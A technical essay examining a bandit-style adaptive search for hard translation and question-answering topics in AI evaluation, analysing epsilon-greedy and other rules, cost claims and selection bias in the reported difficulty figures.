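A lower cap lets the search follow up on more topics but makes it harder to tell them apart. By draw 4,500, about 1,350 draws are follow-ups, meaning second or later draws from a topic. A cap of 25 allows 24 follow-ups per topic, so 1,350 follow-ups can take about 56 topics to the cap. A cap of 5 allows four per topic, enough for about 340 topics. But with a standard deviation of 10 points within each topic, an average of five texts has a standard error of 4.5 points, compared with 2 points for 25 texts.

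The supply of texts can also limit how long a search stays on a topic. Each topic has 25 texts, so a search that never reuses a text has to leave the topic once it has used them all.

### Running draws in batches

Drawing one text at a time is slow, because each choice has to wait for the previous score. If finding, translating and judging a text took 30 seconds, 4,500 draws in sequence would take more than 37 hours. A batched search picks a group of topics, runs them in parallel, and updates the averages after it has all the scores. In batches of 100, the same search would take 45 rounds, or less than half an hour.

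Batching doesn't make exploration worse, because new topics are picked at random, but exploitation depends on the scores. In a batch of 100 with $\varepsilon = 0.7$, about 30 draws are for exploitation. Giving one draw to each of the 30 highest-ranked topics is safer than giving all 30 to the current leader, whose lead may come from a chance result on one text.

Batching can even help. In the example above, a batch of four after draw 8 would go to the four topics with the highest averages: masonry (24), tax (20), enzymes (16) and leases (12). The one-at-a-time search chose the same four topics in draws 9 to 12, but the batch would have reached leases without any cap. The drawback is that the search can't react to results within a batch. Large batches waste the most draws near the end, when few serious candidates remain and much of each batch goes to topics that are clearly out of contention.

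### How many topics the search sees

Each step reaches a new topic with probability 0.7, so seeing all 3,200 takes an expected

$$\frac{3200}{0.7} \approx 4{,}571$$

steps. The standard deviation is only about 44 steps, so nearly every search finishes exploring between draws 4,480 and 4,660. This table compares the expected progress of epsilon-greedy and greedy search:

| Draws so far | Topics seen, epsilon-greedy | Follow-ups, epsilon-greedy | Topics seen, greedy | Follow-ups, greedy |
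|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 3,200 | 2,240 | 960 | 3,200 | 0 |
| 4,500 | 3,150 | 1,350 | 3,200 | 1,300 |
| 6,000 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 2,800 |

By draw 4,500, the two rules have divided their budgets almost identically. Epsilon-greedy's advantage is mostly that it returns to promising topics earlier, starting within the first few draws. An evaluator who runs out of money at draw 2,000 therefore has a list of topics with several scores each. At that point, greedy search has only one score for each of 2,000 topics, so the topics at the top of its list are there mostly by luck.

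In the 2026 revision, Xu and colleagues describe the search as exploring only 6% of the search space, meaning 4,500 of the 80,000 texts. The table shows that after 4,500 texts, the search has sampled about 98% of the topics. It saves money by taking one text from most topics instead of 25.

After 4,500 draws, each topic still has about a 1.6% chance of not having been seen, and the chance that the search has missed at least one of the ten hardest topics is about one in seven. An evaluator could remove this risk with only another hundred or so draws.

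A lower $\varepsilon$ would make the search cover topics much more slowly. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, it would have covered only 1,350 topics (42%) by draw 4,500, and would need over 10,000 draws to cover them all. This could work if hard topics were common, but it would be a poor way to find a single outlier. For question answering, where Xu and colleagues have 5,160 topics, full coverage at $\varepsilon = 0.7$ takes about 7,370 draws.

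Draws also differ in cost, which counting each one as a single unit ignores. If the search fetches texts only when it needs them, the first draw from a topic costs 3.5 cents for a search call plus 7.6 cents for judging. That call returns about eight texts, so the next seven draws cost only the 7.6 cents for judging. Exploring a new topic therefore costs nearly 50% more than following up on one already searched, which is a modest reason to set $\varepsilon$ lower than a count of draws would suggest.

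### Why upper-confidence-bound rules start slowly

An upper-confidence-bound rule, with its bonus for topics that have had few draws, would seem to be the natural solution to the problem with leases. In UCB1, the version that *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) presents, the score of arm $a$ is

$$\bar\mu(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n(a)}},$$

where $\bar\mu(a)$ is the arm's average on a scale from 0 to 1, $n(a)$ is its number of draws and $T$ is the total budget. The rule always picks the arm with the highest score, so an arm can win a draw through a high average or through a lack of evidence.

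The formula divides by $n(a)$, so an arm with no draws has an infinite bonus, and the rule starts by trying every arm once. Xu and colleagues give this as the reason for not relying on such rules. The slow part of the greedy search is its first pass through all the topics, and an upper-confidence-bound rule has the same first pass. It could only improve the search after that pass, which is already fast.

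The paper could have made a stronger case against UCB1, which would also do badly after the first pass. With a budget of 4,500, the bonus is 4.10 after one draw and 2.90 after two. A topic with two draws can score at most 1 + 2.90 = 3.90, which is less than the 4.10 of a topic with one draw and an average of zero. No topic can therefore get a third draw until every topic has had two, which would take 6,400 draws. The search would spend 3,200 draws on the first pass, give the 1,300 highest-scoring topics a second draw, and stop.

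The bonus is so large because it has to allow for scores anywhere between 0 and 1. Assuming a standard deviation of 10 points within a topic would shrink it only to about 82 points after one draw and 58 after two, on the 100-point difficulty scale. A topic would then need a 24-point lead to get its third draw before another topic gets its second.

One way to avoid the first pass is to use a random subset, as Bayati and colleagues do, but for these rules the subset would hold only 67 topics and would almost certainly leave out prisons and jails. Another is a rule described in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, which keeps a set of active arms, applies upper confidence bounds within the set, and adds new arms at a controlled rate. This rule is close to Xu and colleagues' but chooses differently among the topics already seen, and with a small enough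 bonus it might rescue some topics like leases.

Thompson sampling needs no first pass either. It starts with a probability distribution over each arm's mean. At each step, it samples a value at random from every distribution, draws from the arm with the highest value, and updates that arm's distribution. An untried arm still has its starting distribution, so the search can compare it with the others straight away. But with thousands of arms, some untried or barely tried arm nearly always gets a high random value. Bayati and colleagues found that Thompson sampling, like the upper-confidence-bound rules, spent too many draws on poor arms.

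### Guessing difficulty from related topics

Every rule so far treats the topics as unrelated, so a score for "gas welding" doesn't change the estimated difficulty of "oxygen gas welding". A contextual bandit uses features of the topics to share information between them. It can try a third welding topic early if two others were hard, or skip "harpsichord in baroque music" if several other baroque music topics were easy.

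Xu and colleagues measure similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of keywords that two topics share divided by the number of different keywords they have between them. "Gas welding" and "oxygen gas welding" share two keywords out of three, so their similarity is 0.67. A topic's neighbours are the topics that share at least one keyword with it and have at least one draw. The search then works like this:

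1. If any topic has no draws and fewer than two neighbours, draw from a random new topic.
2. Once every topic has either a draw or two neighbours, give each topic a score that combines its own average with its neighbours' averages.
3. Draw from the topic with the highest score that is below the cap, and repeat.

A topic with no draws gets its score entirely from its neighbours' results. After one draw, its own result and the neighbours' results count equally. With more draws, its own average counts more than the neighbours' results.

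Estimating a topic's difficulty from its neighbours did no better than epsilon-greedy in the experiments, probably because topics with similar names aren't similarly hard. If they were, the search could skip whole areas of easy topics and find the hard ones with fewer draws than epsilon-greedy, which has to sample each topic to learn anything about it.

This makes sense because these translation errors come from particular words, which a neighbouring topic may not need. The topic on prisons and jails is hard because English has two words where some systems use one. A topic on prison architecture or prison reform would share a keyword with it, but few of its texts would depend on that distinction.

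I would be careful about reading too much into this result, though.

Two of the five hardest topics, leasehold estates and future interests, are about property law and are almost equally difficult. Their labels may share few keywords, so their Jaccard index could easily be low even though a lawyer would see that they are related.

The rule also combines neighbours crudely. It weights them with a softmax, which gives a neighbour with similarity $s_i$ the weight $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. Because the Jaccard index runs from 0 to 1, the closest neighbour gets at most about 2.7 times the weight of the most distant one. If a topic has one neighbour with a similarity of 0.67 and twenty with a similarity of 0.1, perhaps because they all contain the word "law", the close neighbour gets only about 8% of the weight.

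The rule also ignores how many draws each neighbour's score is based on. If a new topic has two neighbours with one draw each, and those draws scored 42 and 38, its estimated difficulty is about 40. The rule would then choose it ahead of a topic that has averaged 30 over ten texts. So the contextual search could have failed even if related topics tend to be similarly hard.

### What better measures of similarity might change

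A Gaussian process handles both problems more carefully. It is a statistical model that predicts unknown values from known ones, using an estimate of how strongly each pair is correlated. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, use one to predict which inputs a model will fail on. After a single score $y$ for topic $a$, the predicted difficulty of topic $b$ is

$$\mu_b + \frac{k(a,b)}{k(a,a) + \sigma^2}\,(y - \mu_a),$$

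where $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the predictions before the draw, $k(a,b)$ is the covariance between the two topics' difficulties, $k(a,a)$ is the variance of topic $a$'s difficulty, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of texts within a topic.

One unexpectedly hard text moves related topics up the queue, but not straight to the top. Under the earlier assumptions, the average difficulty is 12, and the standard deviation is 5 between topics and 10 within them. A text on gas welding scores 42, which is 30 points above the average. The fraction for gas welding is 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2, so its estimate rises by only 6 points, to 18. If oxygen gas welding has a correlation of 0.8 with gas welding, its estimate rises by 4.8 points. With a correlation of 0.1, it rises by 0.6.

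Huang and colleagues offer two sources for the correlations. One is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, which they adjust using results from past evaluations. Training moves inputs closer together if models tended to get similar scores on them, even if the wording is different. This could capture the link between leasehold estates and future interests, and reduce the influence of a shared word such as "prison" if that word turned out not to help predict scores.

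The other source is earlier models' scores on the same inputs, without any use of the text. If past models tended to fail on two questions together, a new model's failure on one raises the predicted chance that it will fail on the other. Huang and colleagues illustrate such patterns with the results of five models on four benchmarks. This is weak evidence for how common the patterns are, because five models are very few for estimating correlations between questions, and the illustration includes only the questions with the highest and lowest average covariance.

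*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) compares grouping tasks by their text with grouping them by which of 18 models passed or failed them. It uses 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model had failed, drawn from six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Grouping by text left 45% of the tasks outside any group, while grouping by pass/fail results left out 20%. Combining the pass/fail results with a small contribution from the text left out 3%. Most groups formed this way included tasks from more than one benchmark, and some put general-knowledge questions together with programming exercises.

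Saban concludes that the pattern of which models fail a task is a better guide to the type of failure than the task's text. This fits with the poor results from keywords, but 55% of the pass/fail entries were missing, and he filled them in with each model's average, which could make some tasks look more alike than they are. Clear groups also don't prove that a search would find hard topics faster.

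Pass/fail patterns don't help in a first search over a new list of topics, because there are no earlier results to compare. They would be more useful to an evaluator who repeats the search every year. Last year's scores could give each topic a starting estimate, and the new search could begin with the topics that were hard before. It would still need to explore, since the new models may have improved on those topics and may fail on others that earlier models handled well.

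## What the experiments found

Xu and colleagues tested the search rules on stored scores. They collected up to 25 texts for each topic and scored them all in advance. Each rule then drew from these texts and received a score only for the texts it drew. The researchers also used the full set of scores to identify the oracle, the ten topics with the highest average scores across all their stored texts. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

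### Translation

The oracle's ten translation topics have an average difficulty of 24.56. The five hardest, which range from prisons and jails at 39.5 to victim impact statements at 21.0, add up to 141. That leaves an average of about 21 for the other five, so places four to ten are nearly tied.

Random search did so badly that Xu and colleagues call it nearly unusable. Greedy search worked after its first pass, but the version limited to a tenth of the topics missed hard ones by chance, and the version without a cap got stuck on a single topic. Epsilon-greedy did best, with a reported top-10 difficulty within 0.1 of the oracle's by 4,500 draws. It also did well on each language and each translation system separately.

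The "6% of the search space" in the paper's abstract is a share of the stored texts, not of the topics, so it depends on how many texts the researchers chose to store for each topic. The same 4,500 draws would be 1.4% of the search space with 100 texts per topic and 28% with five. The number of draws per topic, about 1.4 here, is a more useful measure of effort.

An appendix to the same paper reports a larger gap to the oracle. After 5,000 draws, epsilon-greedy scores 23.66, 0.9 below the oracle's 24.56. Summed over ten topics, the gap is nine points, about the same as the difference between returning a topic that scores 20.6 and returning leasehold estates, which scores 29.6.

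The larger gap is more plausible because the rule can drop a hard topic after one low-scoring text. Suppose again that texts within a topic vary with a standard deviation of 10, and that the search has no budget to return to topics whose first text scored 15 or below. A topic with a true difficulty of 21 then has a 27% chance of being dropped after one draw. With seven topics near 21, a typical search would drop about two and return slightly easier ones instead. It would also have roughly a one in eight chance of dropping at least one of the two property-law topics near 30. But even a gap of 0.9 is less than 4% of the oracle's difficulty, which would hardly matter to someone building a test set.

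All five of the hardest topics are about law, one of the five broad subjects at the top of the topic list. If each subject supplied a fifth of the topics and had no effect on difficulty, the chance of this would be about one in 3,000. Law may be hard because English legal terms often look like everyday words, and the systems sometimes translate the everyday meaning. In a text explaining "removal", the procedure for moving a lawsuit from state to federal court, a German translation used *Abschiebung* (deportation). Another German translation turned "hearsay" into *Klatsch* (gossip).

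Difficulty seems to cluster by broad subject, even though estimating a topic's difficulty from others that share its keywords didn't improve the search. A search could probably save draws by exploring legal topics more heavily once early results suggested they were hard, but it would then be more likely to miss a hard topic in another field.

### Question answering

For question answering, Xu and colleagues generated 6,000 domains of knowledge with 25 subtopics each. Each domain serves as one topic for the bandit, and each subtopic supplies one question. The researchers removed questions that made sense only alongside their source passage, which left 5,160 domains and about 130,000 subtopics. Three versions of Gemini answered the questions: one without extended reasoning, one with it, and one with access to web search. A question's difficulty is the share of the three versions that got it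 wrong.

Epsilon-greedy again came close to the oracle, this time after about 13,000 draws. That is 10% of the questions, or 2.5 draws per domain, compared with 1.4 per topic in translation.

The difference in scoring may explain the extra draws. A translation score is an average over twelve outputs and can fall anywhere between 0 and 100. A question can score only 0, 33, 67 or 100. All three systems are versions of the same model, so they probably often fail together. If they always did, a domain where Gemini gets 60% of the questions wrong would score 0 on its first draw 40% of the time.

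A domain whose first answer was correct would wait a long time for its second draw. A single wrong answer keeps a domain's average above zero however many correct answers follow, so the rule selects every domain with a recorded error, up to the cap, before any domain that started with a correct answer. Given how well the search did, probably either the hardest domains had very high error rates or many other domains were almost as hard and could replace them. A low cap would also have helped, by sending the search back to the domains that had scored zero.

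This experiment is good evidence that the method works on a second task with a very different kind of score, but weaker evidence about which questions are hard for language models in general, because it included only Gemini models.

### The rerun with an open model

Xu and colleagues also ran the translation pipeline with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model that other groups can run without paying Google. They then used Gemini to score the topics this search chose. The topics' average difficulty was 20.83 after 6,000 draws and 22.13 after 10,000, compared with 30.2 for the oracle.

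The Gemma search reached 73% of the oracle's difficulty with 10,000 draws, whereas the search in the main experiment reached 96% with 5,000, even on the less favourable figure from the appendix. The Gemma search's last 4,000 draws closed only 1.3 points of a 9.4-point gap to the oracle.

More draws probably wouldn't close the rest of the gap. If the topic list was about as long as in the main experiment, the search had tried every topic well before draw 6,000. The gap more likely remains because Gemma and Gemini give bad scores to different translations. The search is guided only by Gemma's scores, so it moves towards the topics where those scores are worst, even if Gemini's scores are worst on other topics.

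The rerun shows that a group with only an open model can find fairly hard topics, but not that the near-oracle result holds with a weaker judge.

### Longer lists of topics

The real list has about 3,200 topics. Xu and colleagues tested the search on longer lists by simulating them, without having a model translate any texts. They fitted a mixture of three bell curves to the measured difficulties of the real topics and drew each simulated topic's average difficulty from that mixture. They then drew the scores of single texts from a bell curve around the topic's average.

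On simulated lists of 10,000 and one million topics, the search came close to the oracle after about 1.5 draws per topic. The setting of $\varepsilon$ largely determines this number. At $\varepsilon = 0.7$, the search needs an expected $1/0.7 = 1.43$ draws per topic to open every topic on a list of any length, so it is nearly done by the time it has opened them all.

Longer lists also contain harder topics. In simulations of up to ten million topics, each tenfold increase in the length of the list raised the difficulty of the hardest topics by about 5 points. Xu and colleagues describe this growth as roughly logarithmic, which means that every tenfold increase adds the same amount. They also describe it as consistent with the square root of the logarithm, which extreme-value theory predicts for bell curves. Under that pattern, however, each tenfold increase would add less than the one before.

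Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives the standard bound. If $n$ values each follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\max(X_1, \ldots, X_n) \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}.$$

For a closer estimate, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate the expected maximum of $n$ independent values, in standard deviations above the mean, as

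$$(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942)^4,$$

for $n$ up to 100 million. The table applies this formula to lists of topics. The last column assumes a standard deviation of 8.1 points between topics, chosen so that the first tenfold increase adds exactly 5.

| Topics | Expected hardest topic (standard deviations above the mean) | Points added by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 5.0 |
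| 100,000 | 4.39 | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 3.9 |
| 10,000,000 | 5.30 | 3.5 |

Four tenfold increases add 16.7 points under this formula, compared with 20 if every increase adds 5. The two curves would be hard to tell apart on a chart, which is probably why both descriptions seemed to fit. With a mixture of bell curves, the gains can also stay steadier for a while than with a single curve, because a longer list includes more topics from the mixture's rarer and more extreme parts. "About 5 points per tenfold increase" is a reasonable summary for lists of a realistic length, but it would overestimate the gain for much longer ones.

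Searching ten times as many topics takes ten times as many draws, so the first extra 5 points require about nine times as many additional draws as the original search used, and the next 5 points require about ninety times as many.

The extra topics could come from a sixth level in the topic tree, which would add as many as 15,625 topics and make the list about five times as long. The predicted gain is 3.5 points, but the simulation draws each new topic's difficulty independently, while real subtopics overlap with their parents. If ten subtopics of "gas welding" mostly yield the same kinds of text, adding them would barely raise the difficulty of the hardest topic. The bound that Nobel gives holds even for dependent values, so it limits the gain from overlapping topics but doesn't guarantee one. Narrower labels could still help by separating a hard distinction from the easier material around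 it, as the label on prisons and jails does. Only a search on a longer list of real topics could show whether the extra topics help.

### Is the search a hundred times cheaper?

The abstract of the 2026 revision says that the search costs 100 times less than exhaustive evaluation. But scoring 4,500 texts instead of 80,000 is a saving of about 18 times. The factor of 100 comes from a different comparison, in the paper's cost table, between epsilon-greedy and random search:

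| Requests | Listed cost | Top-10 difficulty, random search | Top-10 difficulty, epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $104 | 16.3 | 19.7 |
| 200,000 | $1,040 | 17.9 | 25.3 |
| 2,000,000 | $10,403 | 18.2 | 31.8 |

Epsilon-greedy finds topics with a difficulty of 19.7 for $104, while random search reaches only 18.2 after spending a hundred times as much. Taken at face value, these results mean that random search would need more than 100 times the budget to match epsilon-greedy.

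On the real list of topics, though, random search would catch up fairly soon. After drawing all 80,000 stored texts, it would have the same information as the oracle and return the same ten topics, with a difficulty of 24.56. At the prices in the table, 80,000 requests cost $416, four times $104.

The figures for large budgets therefore can't come from the real list, and Xu and colleagues say they estimated performance beyond their actual budget from simulated topics. If the simulated lists are much longer, that would explain why random search does so poorly. Two million random draws over a million topics average two draws per topic, so the final list consists largely of topics that happened to yield two very hard texts. The hundredfold saving is thus a prediction for very large searches, and nobody has measured it on real texts.

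Even the first row is hard to reconcile with the main experiment. Epsilon-greedy was at 19.7 after 20,000 requests in the table, but above 23 after 5,000 draws in the main experiment. This row may also be simulated, since the researchers note that their simulated topics are somewhat easier than the real ones. Or a "request" may mean one translation, in which case 20,000 requests are only about 1,700 draws, and two million are about 167,000, still twice the number of stored texts.

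The saving also depends on what the evaluator would otherwise have done. Scoring five texts from every topic would take 16,000 draws, so the saving over that plan is less than fourfold, although averages of five texts are imprecise. By draw 4,500, ordinary greedy search would save nearly as much as epsilon-greedy, because both follow up only on topics whose first text was hard, and most of the saving comes from that.

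### What a search would actually cost

The cost table understates the cost of quality estimation, apparently because of an error that also affects translation. Xu and colleagues make three search calls for 25 texts, or 0.12 calls per text, and correctly use this rate for the cost of search. But their totals for translation and quality estimation match the stated token counts and prices only if these steps are also counted at 0.12 calls per text, when each text needs at least one translation and one judgment.

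The next table shows the costs recalculated for twelve translations and twelve judgments per text. It uses Gemini's rates for every translation, so the costs for Gemma and Google Translate are approximate.

| | 20,000 requests, as listed | 20,000 draws, recalculated | Search with 4,500 draws | All 80,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding texts | $87 | $87 | $118 | $347 |
| Translation | $2 | $215 | $48 | $858 |
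| Quality estimation | $15 | $1,521 | $342 | $6,084 |
| Total | $104 | $1,823 | $508 | $7,289 |

Finding texts takes more calls for 4,500 draws than for 20,000 because the rate of 0.12 calls per text applies only when all 25 texts fetched for a topic are used. Epsilon-greedy uses only one text from most topics but still needs a whole call to get it. Opening 3,150 topics takes 3,150 calls, and the topics it follows up at length take about a hundred more, for a total six times what the rate of 0.12 would give.

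A live search with 4,500 draws would therefore cost around $500, while scoring everything would cost about $7,300, or about 14 times as much. The reduction in cost is a little smaller than the reduction in draws because the cost includes finding many texts that go unused. Saving nearly $7,000 would still matter to a small research group, especially one that wanted to repeat the search for each new generation of models.

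Two Google discounts could together lower the cost to about $200. Google's price list from October 2026 has the same token prices for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the paper uses, but the first 1,500 prompts with web search each day are free. Spreading the search's calls over three days would therefore make finding texts almost free. Google also halves token prices for jobs submitted in batches, which would suit the batched version of the search. The cost would be higher if the paper's count of 595 output tokens per judgment excludes the model's hidden reasoning, which Google bills as output.

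### What a replay can't test

Because every stored text has a score, a replayed search can be compared with an oracle to see how close it came to the best possible result. But a live search would differ from the replay, mostly in ways that make it harder.

The replay defines a topic's true difficulty as the average score of its 25 stored texts, so a search that draws all 25 estimates it exactly. In a live search, the topic could yield many more texts, and an average of 25 would still have a standard error of about 2 points if the standard deviation between texts is 10 points. The live search would therefore make some mistakes near the bottom of its list that the replay rules out.

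The order of the texts could also matter. A live search would probably return the top results for a topic first, and these may be dictionary-style definitions that are harder or easier to translate than later results. If so, the first draws would give a biased estimate of the topic's difficulty, unlike random draws from a stored set.

The ten random seeds changed the course of the search, but every run used the same topics, texts and scores. Differences between seeds therefore show how much luck in the search affects the result, but they don't measure how much it would change with another list of topics. That change could be large, because the topic "Prisons and jails" alone adds almost 2 points to the oracle's average, and such a topic is on the list only if a language model happened to generate its label.

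The researchers also left about 700 of the generated topics off the list because they were too obscure to supply 25 texts each. These topics are probably harder than the rest, since Xu and colleagues attribute difficulty partly to specialised terms missing from a model's training data, and such terms are more likely in subjects with few web pages. The true ceiling may therefore be higher than the oracle's estimate. If the missing topics were like the others, including them would raise the difficulty of the hardest topics by only about 0.4 points, according to the 5-point rule. Requiring only five texts per topic could keep many of these subjects in the search, but each topic's average would be less certain.

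## Whether the topics that look hardest are hard or lucky

A topic can reach the top of the list because its texts are hard on average, or because the search happened to draw one of its few hard texts. With thousands of topics and only one or two draws from most of them, every topic at the top could be there by luck. Their averages would then overstate how hard they are, an error known as selection bias.

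### How far luck can carry a topic

Suppose all 3,200 topics have a true difficulty of 12, and the scores of single texts follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 10. The search draws one text from each topic and returns the ten topics with the highest scores. These are the top 0.3%, which on a bell curve average about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean. The ten topics therefore appear to have an average difficulty of about 42, although the true difficulty of each is 12.

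The same thing happens with only a few options. *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example by Smith and Winkler in which someone estimates the value of three alternatives that are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. This is also called the winner's curse.

Real topics do differ in difficulty, so part of a high score is usually deserved. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive how large a part. They study language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best on a small set of test items, but the formula also works for topics. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the topics' true difficulties, $e$ the standard deviation of the error in each measured average, and $\kappa$ the number of standard deviations by which the selected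 topics stand out (3.0 for the top ten of 3,200). Then

$$\text{overstatement} = \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,\kappa,$$

and the share of the apparent lead that is real is $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$.

With $s = 5$ and one draw per topic, $e$ is 10. The top ten topics look 27 points harder than they are, and only 20% of their lead over the average topic is real. With 25 draws per topic, $e$ falls to 2, the top ten look about 2 points harder than they are, and 86% of their lead is real.

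Hu and Tang checked their formula by splitting a large set of test items in two, picking the best of four instructions on one part, and scoring it again on the other. When the first part had only 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the best instruction's apparent advantage remained on the other part, depending on the model and task. The formula's predictions of this share were off by about 6 percentage points on average.

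Selection bias has affected ImageNet-v2, a well-known test set that researchers built as a second test set for the image benchmark ImageNet. They chose images partly by how often human annotators agreed that the label fitted. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) found that, among the chosen images, these annotations overstated the true rate of agreement by 2–3%. When the study made selection noisier by using five annotations per image instead of ten, the drop in models' accuracy from the original to the replication grew from 12% to 14%.

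In a topic search, luck mostly affects how hard a topic looks on average, and a hard text drawn by chance may still be a good test item. If models translate it badly, it can go into the test set even if the rest of its topic is easy. But the topic's label won't help the evaluator find more texts like it, because the next 24 texts from that topic will mostly be easy.

### Why some averages are too low

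An adaptive search also has a bias in the opposite direction. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that if a rule draws more often from options that look good, the sample average for each option is too low in expectation. The proof covers greedy search and standard epsilon-greedy.

In the earlier example with twelve draws, the search soon corrected its high average for tax but kept its low average for leases until the last draw. In general, the search corrects errors that make topics look hard but keeps many of the errors that make them look easy.

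Suppose half the texts in each of two topics, A and B, expose an error (score 1) and half don't (score 0). A greedy search draws one text from each topic, then draws a third and final text from the topic with the higher score, or from A if they tie. The table lists the four equally likely results of the first two draws, with averages taken over the possible results of the third.

| First scores (A, B) | Third draw | A's average | B's average | Average of the topic that looks harder |
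|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | B | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0 | A | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1 | A | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of the four | | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

Both topics have a true difficulty of 0.5. Each topic's average is too low in expectation, at 0.44, but the average of whichever topic looks harder is too high, at 0.69. Both can happen because the topic that looks harder changes from run to run and tends to be the one that had good luck in that run.

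Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, separate three sources of bias. Drawing more from options that look good pushes averages down. Stopping early because the results look good pushes them up, and so does choosing which option to report because it looks good. For a single option $k$ that the analyst picked in advance, the bias is

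$$-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu_k, N_k)}{\mathbb{E}[N_k]},$$

where $\hat\mu_k$ is its average and $N_k$ its number of draws. If a higher average goes with more draws, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative.

A topic search with a fixed budget has no bias from stopping. An evaluator who stops as soon as the list looks hard enough would add bias, possibly a lot. In one of Shin and colleagues' examples, the analyst alternates between two options and stops once the first option succeeds. If that option's true success rate is 0.5, its observed success rate at that point averages 0.69.

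The search chooses its final list by the topics' averages, so those averages are subject to both the upward and the downward bias. Shin and colleagues proved that the net bias is upward for one algorithm, a version of upper confidence bounds called lil'UCB, but in general it can be in either direction. For a topic search, the upward bias should be larger wherever many topics have similar averages, which is true of most of the list. The topic on prisons and jails is an exception because it is ten points harder than any other. When a search always ends up choosing that topic, the choice adds no upward bias, so the topic's average would be slightly too low if its number of draws still depends on its early scores.

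The downward bias mostly affects topics that the search abandons, as it nearly did with leases. Nie and colleagues found that the bias nearly disappears in long runs of standard epsilon-greedy, which keeps returning to every option, but remained after 1,000 draws under a greedy rule. Xu and colleagues' rule is purely greedy once it has tried every topic, so the averages of abandoned topics would stay too low. The scores left over from the search are therefore not a reliable guide to which subjects are easy.

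### Estimated and actual difficulty

In an appendix to the 2026 revision, Xu and colleagues compare the difficulty that each search estimated for its ten topics with the actual difficulty of those topics. After 3,000 draws, the figures are:

| Search rule | Estimated difficulty | Actual difficulty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.07 | 15.07 | 25.00 |
| Greedy, no cap | 40.07 | 15.07 | 25.00 |
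| Epsilon-greedy | 21.62 | 19.66 | 1.96 |

Random search finds topics that are 4.6 points easier than those epsilon-greedy finds, even though it looks almost twice as successful when each search is judged by its own estimates.

Epsilon-greedy has a much smaller gap because about 900 of its first 3,000 draws are follow-ups on leading topics, which soon show which of them lead by luck. Random search doesn't retest its leading topics in this way.

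The first two rows are identical, as are all the earlier figures for greedy and random search. At this point greedy search is still on its first pass, taking one text from each new topic. Random search must have done the same or nearly the same in this experiment, although it is allowed to revisit topics.

Xu and colleagues don't report how much texts vary within a topic, but if every topic had just one draw, the gap of 25 points allows a rough estimate. By the overstatement formula, the standard deviation within a topic must be at least 8 points, and it is about 9.5 if the standard deviation between topics is 5. The value of 10 in the examples so far therefore seems about right.

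At 4,000 draws, greedy search without a cap is briefly ahead, with an actual difficulty of 22.06 against 21.50 for epsilon-greedy. This is probably because greedy search has tried all 3,200 topics by then, while epsilon-greedy has tried about 2,800 and so has missed, on average, 1.25 of the ten hardest. If the topics it picks instead are about 5 points easier, its average over ten topics falls by about 0.6, close to the observed difference.

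The appendix also mentions "35k+ topics", which conflicts with the 3,200 in the rest of the paper. The results fit the smaller number. With 35,000 topics, greedy search would still be drawing its first text from each topic at draw 4,000, so nothing would have raised its actual difficulty from 15 to 22. The larger number is probably a mistake, perhaps for 3.5k.

### The gap of zero

By 6,000 draws, the gap for epsilon-greedy is 0.00. This may follow automatically from how the experiment works, so it doesn't necessarily show that the search has eliminated selection bias.

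Epsilon-greedy has tried every topic by about draw 4,570, so all its later draws come from topics it has already tried. A topic that ranks near the top by luck either drops out of the top ten or stays there until the search has used all 25 of its stored texts. The remaining 1,430 or so draws are enough to use up the texts of about 60 topics, even if each topic has been drawn only once before. So by draw 6,000, the search has probably scored every stored text from each of its top ten topics.

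If a topic's actual difficulty is taken to be the average over those same 25 texts, as it is elsewhere in the replay, the gap is zero by construction, even if all ten topics looked harder than they are because of which 25 texts the researchers happened to collect.

Xu and colleagues describe the actual difficulty as "independently measured", but they don't mention a second set of texts. "Independently" may only mean that the measurement doesn't depend on which texts the search drew.

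A real second set would be very unlikely to give a gap of 0.00. With 25 texts per topic in each set and a standard deviation of 10, the difference between the two averages over ten topics would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. Without selection bias, it would round to 0.00 in about one run in 220. Selection bias would push the gap above zero and make 0.00 even less likely.

The comparison at 3,000 draws is more informative, because random search had seen only a small part of each topic by then. But the actual figure there probably still includes the lucky text. If one of the 25 texts scored 40.07 and all 25 average 15.07, the other 24 average about 14.0.

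The same problem affects the oracle, because some of its ten topics were chosen partly because their sampled texts happened to be unusually hard. The overstatement formula suggests that the reported average of 24.56 is about 2 points too high, so new texts from these topics would probably average between 22 and 23. This correction is rough, since it assumes that topic difficulties follow a bell curve, and the topic on prisons and jails is too extreme to fit one well. Either way, the topics would still be much harder than average.

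### Scoring the chosen topics on fresh texts

The remedy is to collect new texts from each of the ten topics after the search has chosen them, and to use only those texts for the published test and its scores. The search didn't use these texts, so luck in the search can't affect their average score.

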